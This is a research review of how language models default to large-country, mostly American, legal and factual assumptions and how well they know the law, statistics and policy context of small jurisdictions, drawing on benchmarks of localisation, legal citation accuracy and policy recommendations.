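LocQA provides little direct evidence about small jurisdictions because of its threshold of a million native speakers. The least populous country in the dataset is Uruguay, with roughly 3.5 million people. If the line continued to smaller populations, a country of 70,000 people would score about 0.35 below one of 5 million, but this is extrapolation. The line cannot continue indefinitely because it would eventually fall below zero, the lowest possible score.

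A model's answer can also count as valid for a place the model didn't consider. For example, if a model answers a question about currency with "the US dollar", that is valid for every territory that uses the dollar. Small jurisdictions that have borrowed much of their law might therefore score well on this measure, except on questions about the provisions that differ.

Population may partly stand in for other factors, such as economic output. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of what models recall about notable events around the world, found that accuracy correlated strongly with a country's total economic output (a rank correlation of 0.77 for questions in the national language) but only weakly with its population. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose among 12 cultures with no information about the user. They picked the United Kingdom in 18.2% of cases and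 the United States in 17.0%, though the United States has about five times as many people. The smallest states have both small populations and small total economies, so under either explanation models would tend to overlook them. The two explanations' predictions differ more for populous, poorer countries such as Nigeria.

### What instruction tuning changes

The LocQA team also compared about a dozen base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The team began each prompt with three solved examples, the same for both versions, so that the base models would answer in the right format. The examples were questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as 2 + 2.

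In every model family, the tuned version had more US bias than the untuned one, but usually less regional bias, measured as the average distance of countries' scores from 1. Larger models had more US bias than smaller ones both before and after tuning.

Longer lists of answers may explain both of these opposite changes. Tuned models gave more distinct valid answers per question, perhaps because training rewards responses that seem thorough. A model that lists the emergency numbers of several Spanish-speaking countries represents those countries more evenly than one that gives only Spain's. But the American number is often among the additions. US bias rose most in the models whose lists grew most (r = 0.95). The link between longer lists and lower regional bias was weaker (r = 0.47) and, with so few models, could easily be chance. The experiment did not directly control list length, so it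 does not prove that longer lists caused either change.

The scoring rule probably explains part of the rise after tuning. A response counts as American if it contains the American answer anywhere, while P_exp stays the same however many answers the response lists. The United States is one of the 20 countries listed for Spanish, so even a complete list of all 20 answers would raise the score. The rise therefore doesn't show that tuned models more often put the United States first.

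### When the question names the country

The team repeated the test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors (r = 0.49), and this correlation was stronger among models with accuracy above 70% (r = 0.64).

A better model can make fewer American errors even if they are a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and gives the American answer in four of those cases, or 10% of its errors. A stronger model gets ten wrong and gives the American answer in three, or 30%. The finding suggests that as models improve, their other mistakes decline faster than American ones. A reviewer checking a capable model's draft might therefore gain relatively more from looking for American rules.

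### The make-up of the pretraining text

The simplest explanation for these defaults is that a model's answer to an underspecified prompt roughly reflects the countries that come up in similar pretraining text. In probability notation, adding up over all countries:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(country | question) × P(answer | country, question)

Suppose that 60% of the training text about keeping payroll records concerned the United States, 20% the United Kingdom and 0.01% Dominica. A model that picked answers at random from this text would give the American rule 60% of the time. But chatbots usually give the most probable answer or one close to it, so nearly all their answers would be American, even though only 60% of the text was. These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have measured the actual shares for legal text.

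*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sampled 175,000 pages from C4, a large collection of English web text used to train models, and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 34, the Philippines one, and Pakistan and Nigeria fewer than one each, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that American servers also hosted most of the pages in five collections, and that other English-speaking countries hosted most of the rest. A server's location is only a rough guide to where an author lives, since a Barbadian ministry may rent space on an American server. Even so, these figures suggest that the amount a country publishes online matters more than its population.

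Spelling is another rough measure of which countries dominate the training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that American spellings outnumbered British ones in all six pretraining collections examined, making up between 73% and 87% of the total. Spelling only indicates dialect, though, so a British spelling could come from the United Kingdom or from a small country such as Barbados.

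How often a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong correlation (r = 0.93) between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and whether the model could state it correctly.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied what a model produces when it has seen little about a place, using OLMo-7B because outsiders can search its training text. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was likely to eat or wear, and the researchers checked whether the training text strongly linked each food or garment to that culture. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more strongly linked items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For 65 of the 110 cultures,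 none of the garments the model named were strongly linked to the culture.

The model filled the gaps partly with generic items, such as jeans, and partly with items from other cultures, such as kimonos for South Koreans. The more documents on the topic mentioned a culture, the more often its foods and garments appeared in answers about other cultures. Foods with a strong link to Mexico made up about 42% of the answers about Mexicans, but the answers about Trinidad contained no food with a strong link to it. Trinidad and Tobago, with roughly 1.4 million people, is one of the few small jurisdictions in any of this research.

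A large-country assumption could arise in the same way, if a model trained on little text about a small country's licensing system substitutes a generic regulator or one from a country with more coverage in its training data. This is a conjecture, since the experiment covered only food and clothing in one fairly small model. A small country's government may also not have put its statutes online, which would keep them out of the pretraining text.

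The language of a prompt would change P(country | question). Image captions, though a different kind of data, show how the countries mentioned can vary by language. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions over-represent countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, while Japanese captions mention Japan most. This fits Wang and Suresh's finding that prompts in Chinese produced Chinese rules instead of American ones.

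*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) disputes that the make-up of training data explains why models' survey answers look Western. AceGPT-7B had extra training on Arabic text but did not move towards Arab values, and three Chinese-developed Qwen2.5 models stayed in the self-expression half of the World Values Survey map. The paper attributes much of the Western pattern to how researchers survey the models, using ten questions in English. This objection is weaker for questions about institutions, where changing the language affects the answers much more. To test the training-data explanation properly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of national law and compare their defaults.

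### Who writes and rates the tuning data

Instruction tuning uses much less text than pretraining, and developers choose or commission that text themselves. If American raters give higher marks to answers that match their experience, tuning could strengthen a model's tendency to default to American assumptions. A rater in Ohio, for example, may see nothing wrong with an answer that refers every tax question to the Internal Revenue Service.

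Language models may favor populous countries partly because the people who rate their answers live there. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published practices, reports that the people who rated answers for one of Anthropic's early assistants all lived in the United States. In the passages it quotes about Claude 3, Anthropic says it works with companies that manage data workers but does not say where the workers live.

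Some datasets draw on more countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments, used raters from dozens of them. Canada supplied 10.8% of the raters for general questions. Belize, which has about 400,000 people, supplied none for general questions, 0.1% for coding and 0.2% for multilingual tasks. Even if raters were drawn from each country in exact proportion to its population, hardly any of them would know how a ministry in Belize works.

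Ryan, Held and Yang compared models before and after tuning in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). Every tuning procedure they tested brought models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Llama 2 began 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion and ended 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Tuning also improved accuracy unevenly across speakers. In a game in which the model guessed a word from a conversation, the first stage of tuning raised one model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

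However, another part of that study suggests that raters' preferences may not pass directly into a model. Ryan and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that scores candidate answers during tuning. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ratings in a 2017 opinion poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The chat model tuned with those scores barely reflected that ranking and stayed close to its base model, probably because the tuning prompts seldom asked for opinions about countries. Similarly, tuning may hardly affect a model's defaults on fisheries licensing if few of the prompts concern fisheries. GPT-4 also produced the ratings used for three of the study's four main chat models, so the nationality of human raters could have affected those models only indirectly.

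Studies have reached different conclusions about where bias arises. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), Bladon and Bent asked seven pairs of base and tuned models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Tuning moved six of the seven models toward the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their multiple-choice format may not reveal preferences that the base models already have.

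By contrast, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that a model's cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment) come mainly from pretraining. The researchers swapped tuning datasets between base models, and each model largely kept the biases it started with. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a similar result for social stereotypes in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

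These studies measured different things, so the biases they found need not all come from the same training stage. LocQA is the most relevant to default jurisdictions, and it suggests that pretraining and tuning both contribute, since base models already had some US bias and tuning increased it. Swapping tuning datasets, as one study did for cognitive biases, could show how much each stage contributes to legal defaults, but no published study appears to have tried this. The idea that the raters' home countries cause the increase is still a conjecture.

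### Local knowledge that goes unused

A model may default to an American answer even when it can produce the local one. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues describe an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025). When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, the usual colour in America, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

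They measured this difference in seven models using English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question offered two answers, one American and one from a country where people speak the other language. The explicit–implicit localisation gap is the difference between the model's success when the prompt says where the user lives and its success when it has only the language to go on:

Gap = P(local answer | English question with the country stated) − P(local answer | question in the local language, no country stated)

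The gap usually exceeded 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion version. The next table shows how often answers were local in each set of questions.

| Type of question | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is likelier | 42.6% | 100% |
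| Which personal name is likelier | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Cultural questions written by a model | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| Questions from an existing cultural benchmark | 75.2% | 86.0% |

Naming the country doesn't teach the model local names or cities, so in these cases the model already knew them. Veselovsky and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the average difference between the model's internal states with and without a stated country, then adding that difference to its internal states while it processed a prompt that named no country. This raised the share of local answers about cities from 42.6% to as much as 79.7%.

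Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish, city or currency, greatly reduced the gap. An official who pastes in a budget table may therefore give the model a useful cue by accident, but some cues are ambiguous. Mentioning the Eastern Caribbean dollar, for example, narrows the possibilities only to eight governments with different statutes.

All the countries in this experiment are populous, and each question offered only two answers. If a model was trained on a lot of text about Turkey, telling it that the user lives there may be enough to make it use what it learned. This may not work as well for a country that hardly appears in the training text, because the model would have little knowledge to draw on.

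### Transfer between languages

Developers want a model to be able to use facts it learned in English when it answers in other languages, such as when it answers a chemistry question in Greek. They therefore use cross-lingual alignment, a family of methods that make a model represent sentences with the same meaning similarly in every language. This is a problem for questions like "What is the emergency number?", because the answer depends on the country even though the question means the same thing in every language.

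In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), Han, Agrawal and Briakou measured what a model gains and loses from cross-lingual alignment. They applied four alignment methods to Gemma 3 12B and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One set of questions had universal answers, and the other was about everyday local life, with country names removed.

All four methods improved average accuracy on the universal questions and reduced it on the local ones. Training the model to use its English knowledge when answering in other languages reduced local accuracy the most, by 3.4 points, while raising universal accuracy by 1.9 points. Training on 6,000 English requests and answers translated into the other languages reduced local accuracy the least and raised universal accuracy by 0.9 points, but a translated answer can still carry American content into the new language.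 As training progressed, models became more likely to choose answers associated with the United States or United Kingdom when asked questions in other languages.

Han and colleagues recovered some of the lost knowledge by pushing the models' internal activity towards local answers. In the model with the mildest training, this raised accuracy on the local questions from 46.9% to 48.1%. They recovered less in models with stronger alignment. Because they varied the training and measured the effect, their experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models, but it covered only one base model and included no questions about drafting law.

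This trade-off matters more in small jurisdictions with their own national language than in English-speaking ones such as Dominica. A national language should identify the country almost perfectly, but alignment may weaken that cue. The trade-off does not explain why an English prompt from Dominica gets American rules, because the request is already in English.

Writing in the national language involves a trade-off, because a model may understand that language less well than English but have better access to local knowledge in it. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages. To separate these two effects, the study subtracted each model's ability in English from its ability in the local language, first on local questions and then on universal ones, and subtracted the second result from the first.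 In Telugu and Nepali, the average difference was −0.27 on local questions and −1.22 on universal ones, on the study's ability scale, a gap of 0.95. Models were therefore worse in these languages than in English on both kinds of question, but by much less on the local ones.

The result was positive in 98% of the combinations of language and model in the main comparison. Using a local language therefore seems to help models recall local knowledge, even where a poor command of the language hides the benefit. Zhang and colleagues did not test Icelandic, Faroese or Maltese. If the pattern holds for those languages, an official in Iceland who writes in Icelandic would give the model a better cue to the country but might get a less competent answer overall.

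## What models know about the law and facts of a named small jurisdiction

Naming the place in a prompt specifies whose rules the user wants, but the model may still get those rules wrong. It may lack a rule because the statute was rare or absent in its training text, or it may have an outdated version, such as a fine that the legislature has since raised. It may also fill the gap with another country's rule, which is the failure closest to a large-country assumption. In LocQA's test with the country stated, some of the remaining errors were American answers.

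A wrong answer does not show why the model made the error. Suppose an official in Dominica asks how much notice a landlord must give a tenant, and the model answers with a period from an English act. The model may have no information about Dominica's law, or Dominica may once have copied the English rule and later changed it. Most tests record only whether an answer is right, so they are better at measuring how often models fail than how often they borrow another country's rules.

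### Everyday legal problems in three cities

Statute books differ in size and organisation, which makes it hard to compare how well a model knows the law of two places. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, used functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts with a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. They took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and rewrote each as a short scenario without local terms. In one, a landlord had not returned a tenant's deposit 45 days after the lease ended.

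GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all current in late 2024, received every scenario in three versions, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the summaries. A mostly accurate summary or a citation that was one subsection off counted as a minor error, and anything worse counted as a major error. The table shows the percentage of answers with any error, with major errors in parentheses.

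| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 (13) | 58 (40) | 55 (38) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 (25) | 57 (36) | 65 (46) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 (34) | 49 (36) | 63 (54) |
| All three | 45 (24) | 55 (37) | 61 (46) |

Differences this large between cities would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The models invented a whole law in only 0.5% of answers. Their usual error was to cite a real act but invent a provision or describe the act wrongly. A reviewer who checks only that the act exists would miss nearly all of these errors.

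Gemini's figures are too favourable. About a quarter of its answers were that no written law applied, and the error rate counts these as error-free. Without them, Gemini's error rate is 64% in Los Angeles, 66% in London and 83% in Sydney.

None of the three places is a small jurisdiction. California law applies in Los Angeles and covers 39 million people, while New South Wales law applies in Sydney and covers 8 million. Curran and colleagues suggest that error rates may be higher still in much smaller places, but they did not test any. Their best evidence comes from Australia. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all of the answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. That comparison covers only two statutes, with about 30 answers for each, and counts minor slips as errors.

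Population does not explain the whole pattern, since England has more people than California but a higher error rate. How the law is organised may matter too. California gathers most of its rules into a few large codes, and the Los Angeles answers cited only 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London and 62 for Sydney.

### Answers that vary between samples

The researchers asked each question ten times and evaluated the most common word-for-word answer. The more often that answer appeared, the less likely it was to be wrong. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones. These figures compare average error rates at each level of repetition, so the link for any single answer is weaker. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was about −0.6, which could be due to chance.

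As a quick check, an official could ask a model the same question several times in fresh conversations and treat differing answers as a warning sign. However, consistent answers can still be wrong. A model whose training data repeats an English rule thousands of times could give that rule for Dominica every time, so this check may be worst at catching large-country assumptions. No published study appears to have tested this.

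### Rules attached to the wrong legal system

A newer benchmark, *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether models borrow rules from other jurisdictions. It contains 385 sets of facts and describes how the law of China, California and Germany applies to each, sometimes with different results. In one, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may need a guardian's approval in China and a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

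In the simplest task, the question named one jurisdiction and the model chose among several conclusions. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max scored between 97.8% and 100%. In the hardest task, the model had to match each of three jurisdictions to its own conclusion. Claude got all three right in 86.9% of cases, Qwen in 71.8%, GPT-5.6 in 43.7% and Gemini in 40.5%.

Both results should be read with some caution. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all gave the same answer, so near-perfect scores on the simple task are to be expected. The low matching scores are harder to explain, because close relatives of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had already answered those questions correctly. When GPT-5.6 failed, it also tended to get all three jurisdictions wrong, whereas swapping two legal systems would leave one right. Part of its low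 score may therefore come from trouble with the task format. Claude's 13% failure rate is probably a better guide to how often a strong model actually confuses legal systems.

The models were much worse at naming the law that supports a correct conclusion. On the simple task, the four models' citations scored 46% to 61% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong sources. A draft bill has to refer to existing acts by name and section, so this weakness may matter more in drafting than in answering ordinary legal questions.

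China, California and Germany also have distinctive legal vocabularies, which help a model tell their laws apart. A model might more easily confuse the laws of Barbados, Grenada and England, which share a language and much of their terminology.

### Factual recall by country

Policy drafts rely on facts as well as law. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, for about 200 countries and territories each. They measured the error of each answer as

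error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's figure and b the correct one. An answer of 80 when the truth is 100 has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa, and it rose from 0.35 in high-income countries to 0.48 in low-income ones. The best model's overall average was 0.19.

*WorldBench* also found that answers from 13 of the 20 models best matched figures for 2021, two years before the models came out. A slightly old unemployment rate may do little harm in a briefing paper, but an old version of a statute can be wrong. Answers were unreliable even when they named a source, and the 650 that mentioned the World Bank had an average error of 0.47. Variation between repeated answers predicted error well for population (a correlation of 0.75), moderately for most other statistics, and not at all for output per worker.

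Later tests use harder questions and newer models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mostly from school, university and licensing exams, and sorts them by how much the answer depends on the place. The prompts named the country each question came from. The table shows accuracy on questions in their original language. Random guessing would score 25%.

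| Type of question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| Answer varies by jurisdiction, such as a speed limit | 76.2% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Widely documented fact about a place | 86.1% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Fact recorded mainly in local sources | 72.5% | 67.0% | 75.2% |

These results are fairly encouraging for countries that the test covers well. Once the prompt named the country, questions about local rules were only slightly harder than questions about mathematics or biology. Scores dropped more, by 11 to 16 points, between widely documented facts and facts that appear mainly in local sources. Much of a small jurisdiction's law is probably in the second group, because few people outside it write about its law. However, GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and its labels matched human labels about 80% of the time.

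Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models seem to lack entirely. They counted the questions on which 23 models together did no better than guessing in either English or the original language. These made up 13.6% of the questions about facts tied to a place, and more than 30% in a few countries. The count leaves out questions about rules that vary by jurisdiction, because a wrong answer might come from another country's rule and would not prove that the fact was missing.

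### Population, income or online text

There is only weak evidence that recall depends on population itself. If it did, small jurisdictions would be at a disadvantage everywhere. In *WorldBench*, the correlation between a country's population and the error was only −0.14, but a few very populous countries such as India and China dominate that calculation, so it is little guide to the smallest places. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of missing facts among countries with many questions, and Nigeria has more than 200 million people.

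Income predicted error better than the size of the economy did in *WorldBench*, where error correlated most strongly with output per worker (−0.40) and only weakly with total output (−0.19). *TiEBe*, which asked about news events, did find a strong link with total output. The results may differ because the tests asked about different kinds of facts. The World Bank publishes the same statistics for every country, but the press covers large economies far more than small ones. In *TiEBe*, average accuracy for 12 of the 22 countries was at least 20 points lower than for the United States. The test took its events from Wikipedia's yearly lists, which had 4,466 entries for the United Kingdom and 65 for Papua New Guinea. Countries with too few entries could not be included, which would rule out many small states.

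Models may do better on rich countries partly because those countries are easier to guess. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that four models, including GPT-5, estimated social norms more accurately for more developed societies. Most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how typical each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between situations. If predictability explains part of the advantage, a rich jurisdiction with unusual institutions, such as Liechtenstein, could still be difficult for models.

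The amount of text about a place is the most plausible explanation for how well models know it, but researchers have mostly measured it indirectly. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used internet access and income per person. Predictions were more accurate where both were higher, but neither explained more than about a quarter of the differences in accuracy between countries.

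A more direct test did not involve countries. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The values of α, β and γ were fitted to the data. The number of parameters and the number of publications together explained 60% of the variation.

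In the simpler linear version of this relationship, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family of models. If law worked the same way, a jurisdiction with a thousandth of California's coverage would score about 0.24 lower, and a model ten times as large would make up most of the difference. The exact numbers will not carry over, because statutes are not academic references, but the result suggests that today's largest models may know small places considerably better than the models in older tests did.

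### Tests that include small jurisdictions

No published benchmark appears to test models on the statutes of any Caribbean or Pacific state, or of Malta, Iceland or the Channel Islands. *INCLUDE-2.0* contains 490 questions from Estonia, 42 from Cyprus and 15 from Belize. The Belizean questions are in Spanish, although the country's official language is English.

Existing tests for small places mainly concern language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an Icelandic leaderboard with six tests, including grammar, reading comprehension and facts from Wikipedia. *MELABenchv1* (2025) covers language tasks in Maltese, and *CaLMQA* (2024) includes cultural questions in Fijian, Samoan and Tongan. A model could do well on all of them without having seen any legislation from these countries.

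*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) prompted Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, for eight statistics about AI in each of 213 countries and territories, many of them small. Of the model's answers, 44% were statements that it had no data and 11% contained a number or fact. Of the 30 places that most often got a no-data answer, 14 have fewer than 1.5 million people, including Barbados, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, the Faroe Islands and Palau. Small jurisdictions make up roughly a third of the world's countries and territories, so they are somewhat over-represented among the 30.

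Antigua and Barbuda was among the 20 places for which the model most often gave numbers, but Hung did not check whether they were correct. An official is safer being told that the model has no data on Palau than being given an invented figure for Antigua. The audit therefore shows where the model declined to answer, not where it was least accurate.

A small state could commission a proper test of models' legal knowledge without enormous expense. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses 1,042 questions that legal experts checked. The easiest questions cover whether a rule exists or which authority is responsible for a matter, and harder ones cover exceptions, precedents and whether a rule is still in force. The easy questions alone would expose many of the institutional errors that matter in a policy draft.

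### Why small bodies of law are difficult

Courts quote a large country's statutes, law firms explain them and students write about them, so a model's training data contains the same rule many times in different words. In a jurisdiction of 70,000 people, courts may never have interpreted some sections of a statute. *Caveat Lector* (2024) describes research that found this effect even within the United States, where models knew most about prominent precedents and less about smaller courts and local law.

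Amendments cause a different problem. Large countries usually consolidate their statutes, merging every amendment into one current text. Without consolidation, the law consists of the original act and a series of later acts with instructions such as "delete 'thirty' and substitute 'sixty'". A reader has to apply all of these in sequence to find the current rule. A model trained on the original act, or one that finds only that act in a search, will give an outdated answer and cite a genuine source for it.

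Some statutes are not online at all. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, says that Caribbean laws are not readily available online and the region has no designated website for them. When an official asks about such a law, the AI has to search news stories and opinion pieces that mention it. A newspaper report that parliament raised a fine may omit the section number, the exceptions or the date the change took effect. Daley contrasts this with the United Kingdom, where the laws are online and AI can produce a "fairly accurate" starting point. She is an experienced drafter, but nobody appears to have measured the difference.

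Inherited wording probably makes the third failure, borrowing another country's rule, more likely. Many former colonies kept or copied British statutes and then changed particular periods, penalties or authorities. If a Caribbean act matches an English one in all but a single number, almost all the relevant training text will give the English number. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common facts suppress the recall of related rare ones. They suggest that this may happen because a model has to store far more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap, and a rare one may be too weak to stand out from the interference. Two nearly identical statutes would presumably overlap more than most, but no one has tested this directly.

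### Ranking places and knowing their law

Francisco Kerche, Mark Graham and Matthew Zook put 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT for *The Silicon Gaze* and found that it favours the United States and Western Europe when it compares places. According to the University of Kentucky, ChatGPT placed almost all low-income countries at the bottom when asked "Where are people smarter?" Its rankings of neighbourhoods within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divides.

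This very large audit measured the model's associations with each place, not its knowledge of the law there. A question about where people are smarter has no correct answer, whereas anyone with the statute can check the length of a notice period in Samoa. A place's rank therefore doesn't show whether the model can quote its law correctly. A model might rank Luxembourg near the top of every list and still misquote its employment code.

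The two problems may still share a cause. The study attributes the rankings partly to training data that favours places with extensive English-language coverage, and a shortage of text about a place would also weaken a model's recall of its law.

### Small jurisdictions that may be well served

Some small jurisdictions are in a much better position than the Caribbean states Daley describes. Iceland, Malta and Jersey publish consolidated legislation free online, and Saint Lucia's Attorney General's Chambers has published the country's revised laws. A model with web search can read the current rule when a complete official text is available, and retrieval may help further.

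Small size could be an advantage here. A short statute book is easier to search and keep current than a large country's. Most small states also have no provinces with their own laws, so they lack the layer where the Sydney answers were weakest, although many have regional treaties to consider. Icelandic statutes are written in a language that hardly any other country uses, so a model is unlikely to mistake a foreign act for one of them.

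Publishing laws online does not guarantee that models will answer accurately without web search. The United Kingdom's statutes were online in 2024, but the models in *Place Matters*, which had no web search, still made errors in 55% of their answers about London. Those models are now two years old. To find out how much publication helps, researchers could test current models on the same legal problems for Jersey and for a Caribbean island of similar size, with and without search.

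## Whether a model's policy recommendations change with the place

Competent officials can disagree about whether a city should spend its housing money on shelters or rent vouchers, so tests of policy advice need a different standard from tests of legal knowledge. Researchers have compared models' recommendations with local experts' choices, actual government budgets, lawmakers' stated reasons for bills and the results of economic studies, but only one of these tests includes a small jurisdiction.

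### Homelessness policy in four cities

For *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025), Le Coz, Liu and colleagues created 170 scenarios in which a charity must choose among four policies for reducing homelessness. Forty are set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, a city of about 100,000 people in Indiana. The other ten name no place. In one Barcelona scenario, €24 million of EU recovery money could pay for 92 container apartments, flats in cheaper neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, or a community land trust. The team wrote the first scenario with local experts. GPT-4.1 generated the rest, and researchers and experts reviewed them for realism.

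Six models, of which GPT-4.1 was the newest, then chose and ranked policies. Two experts from each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked the options in ten of the scenarios about their own city. For scenarios that named no place, the models' rankings were compared with those of one expert from each city. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's first choice matched an expert's. A random choice would match 25% of the time.

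| Scenarios | Experts' city | GPT-4.1 matched the experts | Experts matched one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | South Bend | 50% | 20% |
| Local | Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Local | Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| No place named | South Bend | 60% | 33% across the three cities |
| No place named | Barcelona | 40% | 33% across the three cities |
| No place named | Johannesburg | 20% | 33% across the three cities |

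When the scenario named no place, GPT-4.1 agreed most with the American expert, from South Bend, and its agreement with the South African expert was no better than chance. Le Coz and colleagues hypothesize that American writing about homelessness may be over-represented in the training text. However, the three percentages stand for only six, four and two matches out of ten. If GPT-4.1 were equally likely to agree with the American and the South African expert, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in six. The experts agreed with one another less often (33%) than GPT-4.1 agreed with them on average (40%), so the American expert may simply have preferred the same policies that GPT-4.1 recommended.

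On local scenarios the gap between cities seems to vanish, but the experts' disagreements hide part of it. When two experts choose different policies, a model can match only one of them. If they agree on a share *a* of the scenarios, the highest average agreement a model can reach is

maximum = a + (1 − a)/2

This gives 60% for South Bend and 75% for the other two cities. GPT-4.1 was 10 points below the maximum in South Bend, 25 below in Barcelona and 20 below in Johannesburg. The full rankings are also weak evidence of a poorer fit in Johannesburg, the only city where the experts' rankings correlated more strongly with each other (0.50) than with the model's (0.28). With ten scenarios per city, these differences could be due to chance.

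Each local scenario also gave the model at least 80 words of background and four options designed for that city, so the model did not have to work out which policies were possible there. An official who asks for a draft usually wants the model to supply the options, and that is the step where it is most likely to make a large-country assumption. GPT-4.1 did write most of the options in this benchmark, but the experts only ranked them and did not score whether each would work.

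Le Coz and colleagues also told four other models that the scenario was set in Johannesburg and asked them to take the location into account. The models' agreement with the main Johannesburg expert rose, even on scenarios that already described the city. Veselovsky and colleagues similarly found that, for names and cities, stating the country brought out knowledge the models already had. However, the Johannesburg result measures agreement with only one expert, whose view is not the only reasonable one.

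Macau, with about 700,000 people, is the only small jurisdiction in the benchmark, and no Macau expert ranked the options. The results therefore show how often models agreed with one another about Macau but not whether their choices suited it. All the scenarios were in English, although Macau's official languages are Chinese and Portuguese.

### A preference for immediate safety

The policy options are based on the capability approach, a theory of human development that judges policies by what they enable people to do and be. Experts tended to choose policies that built skills, gave homeless people a say in decisions or connected them with others. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protected people from immediate physical harm. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, an expert preferred grants to convert buildings into stable housing, while GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park.

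This preference appeared in the American city too, so it does not look like an American policy carried abroad. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes a related pattern in answers about poverty and homelessness, where models under-reported systemic remedies such as reforming landlords' practices. Its evidence on housing is preliminary, but it addresses which policies a model mentions at all, which the four-option scenarios do not test.

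Consulting several models may not add much variety. In the homelessness study, all the models except Granite 3.1 8B made the same first choice about 70% to 80% of the time. Granite was the smallest model, along with GPT-4.1 Mini. The models' written justifications were more alike than their full rankings, so an official who compared only the justifications could overestimate how much the models agree.

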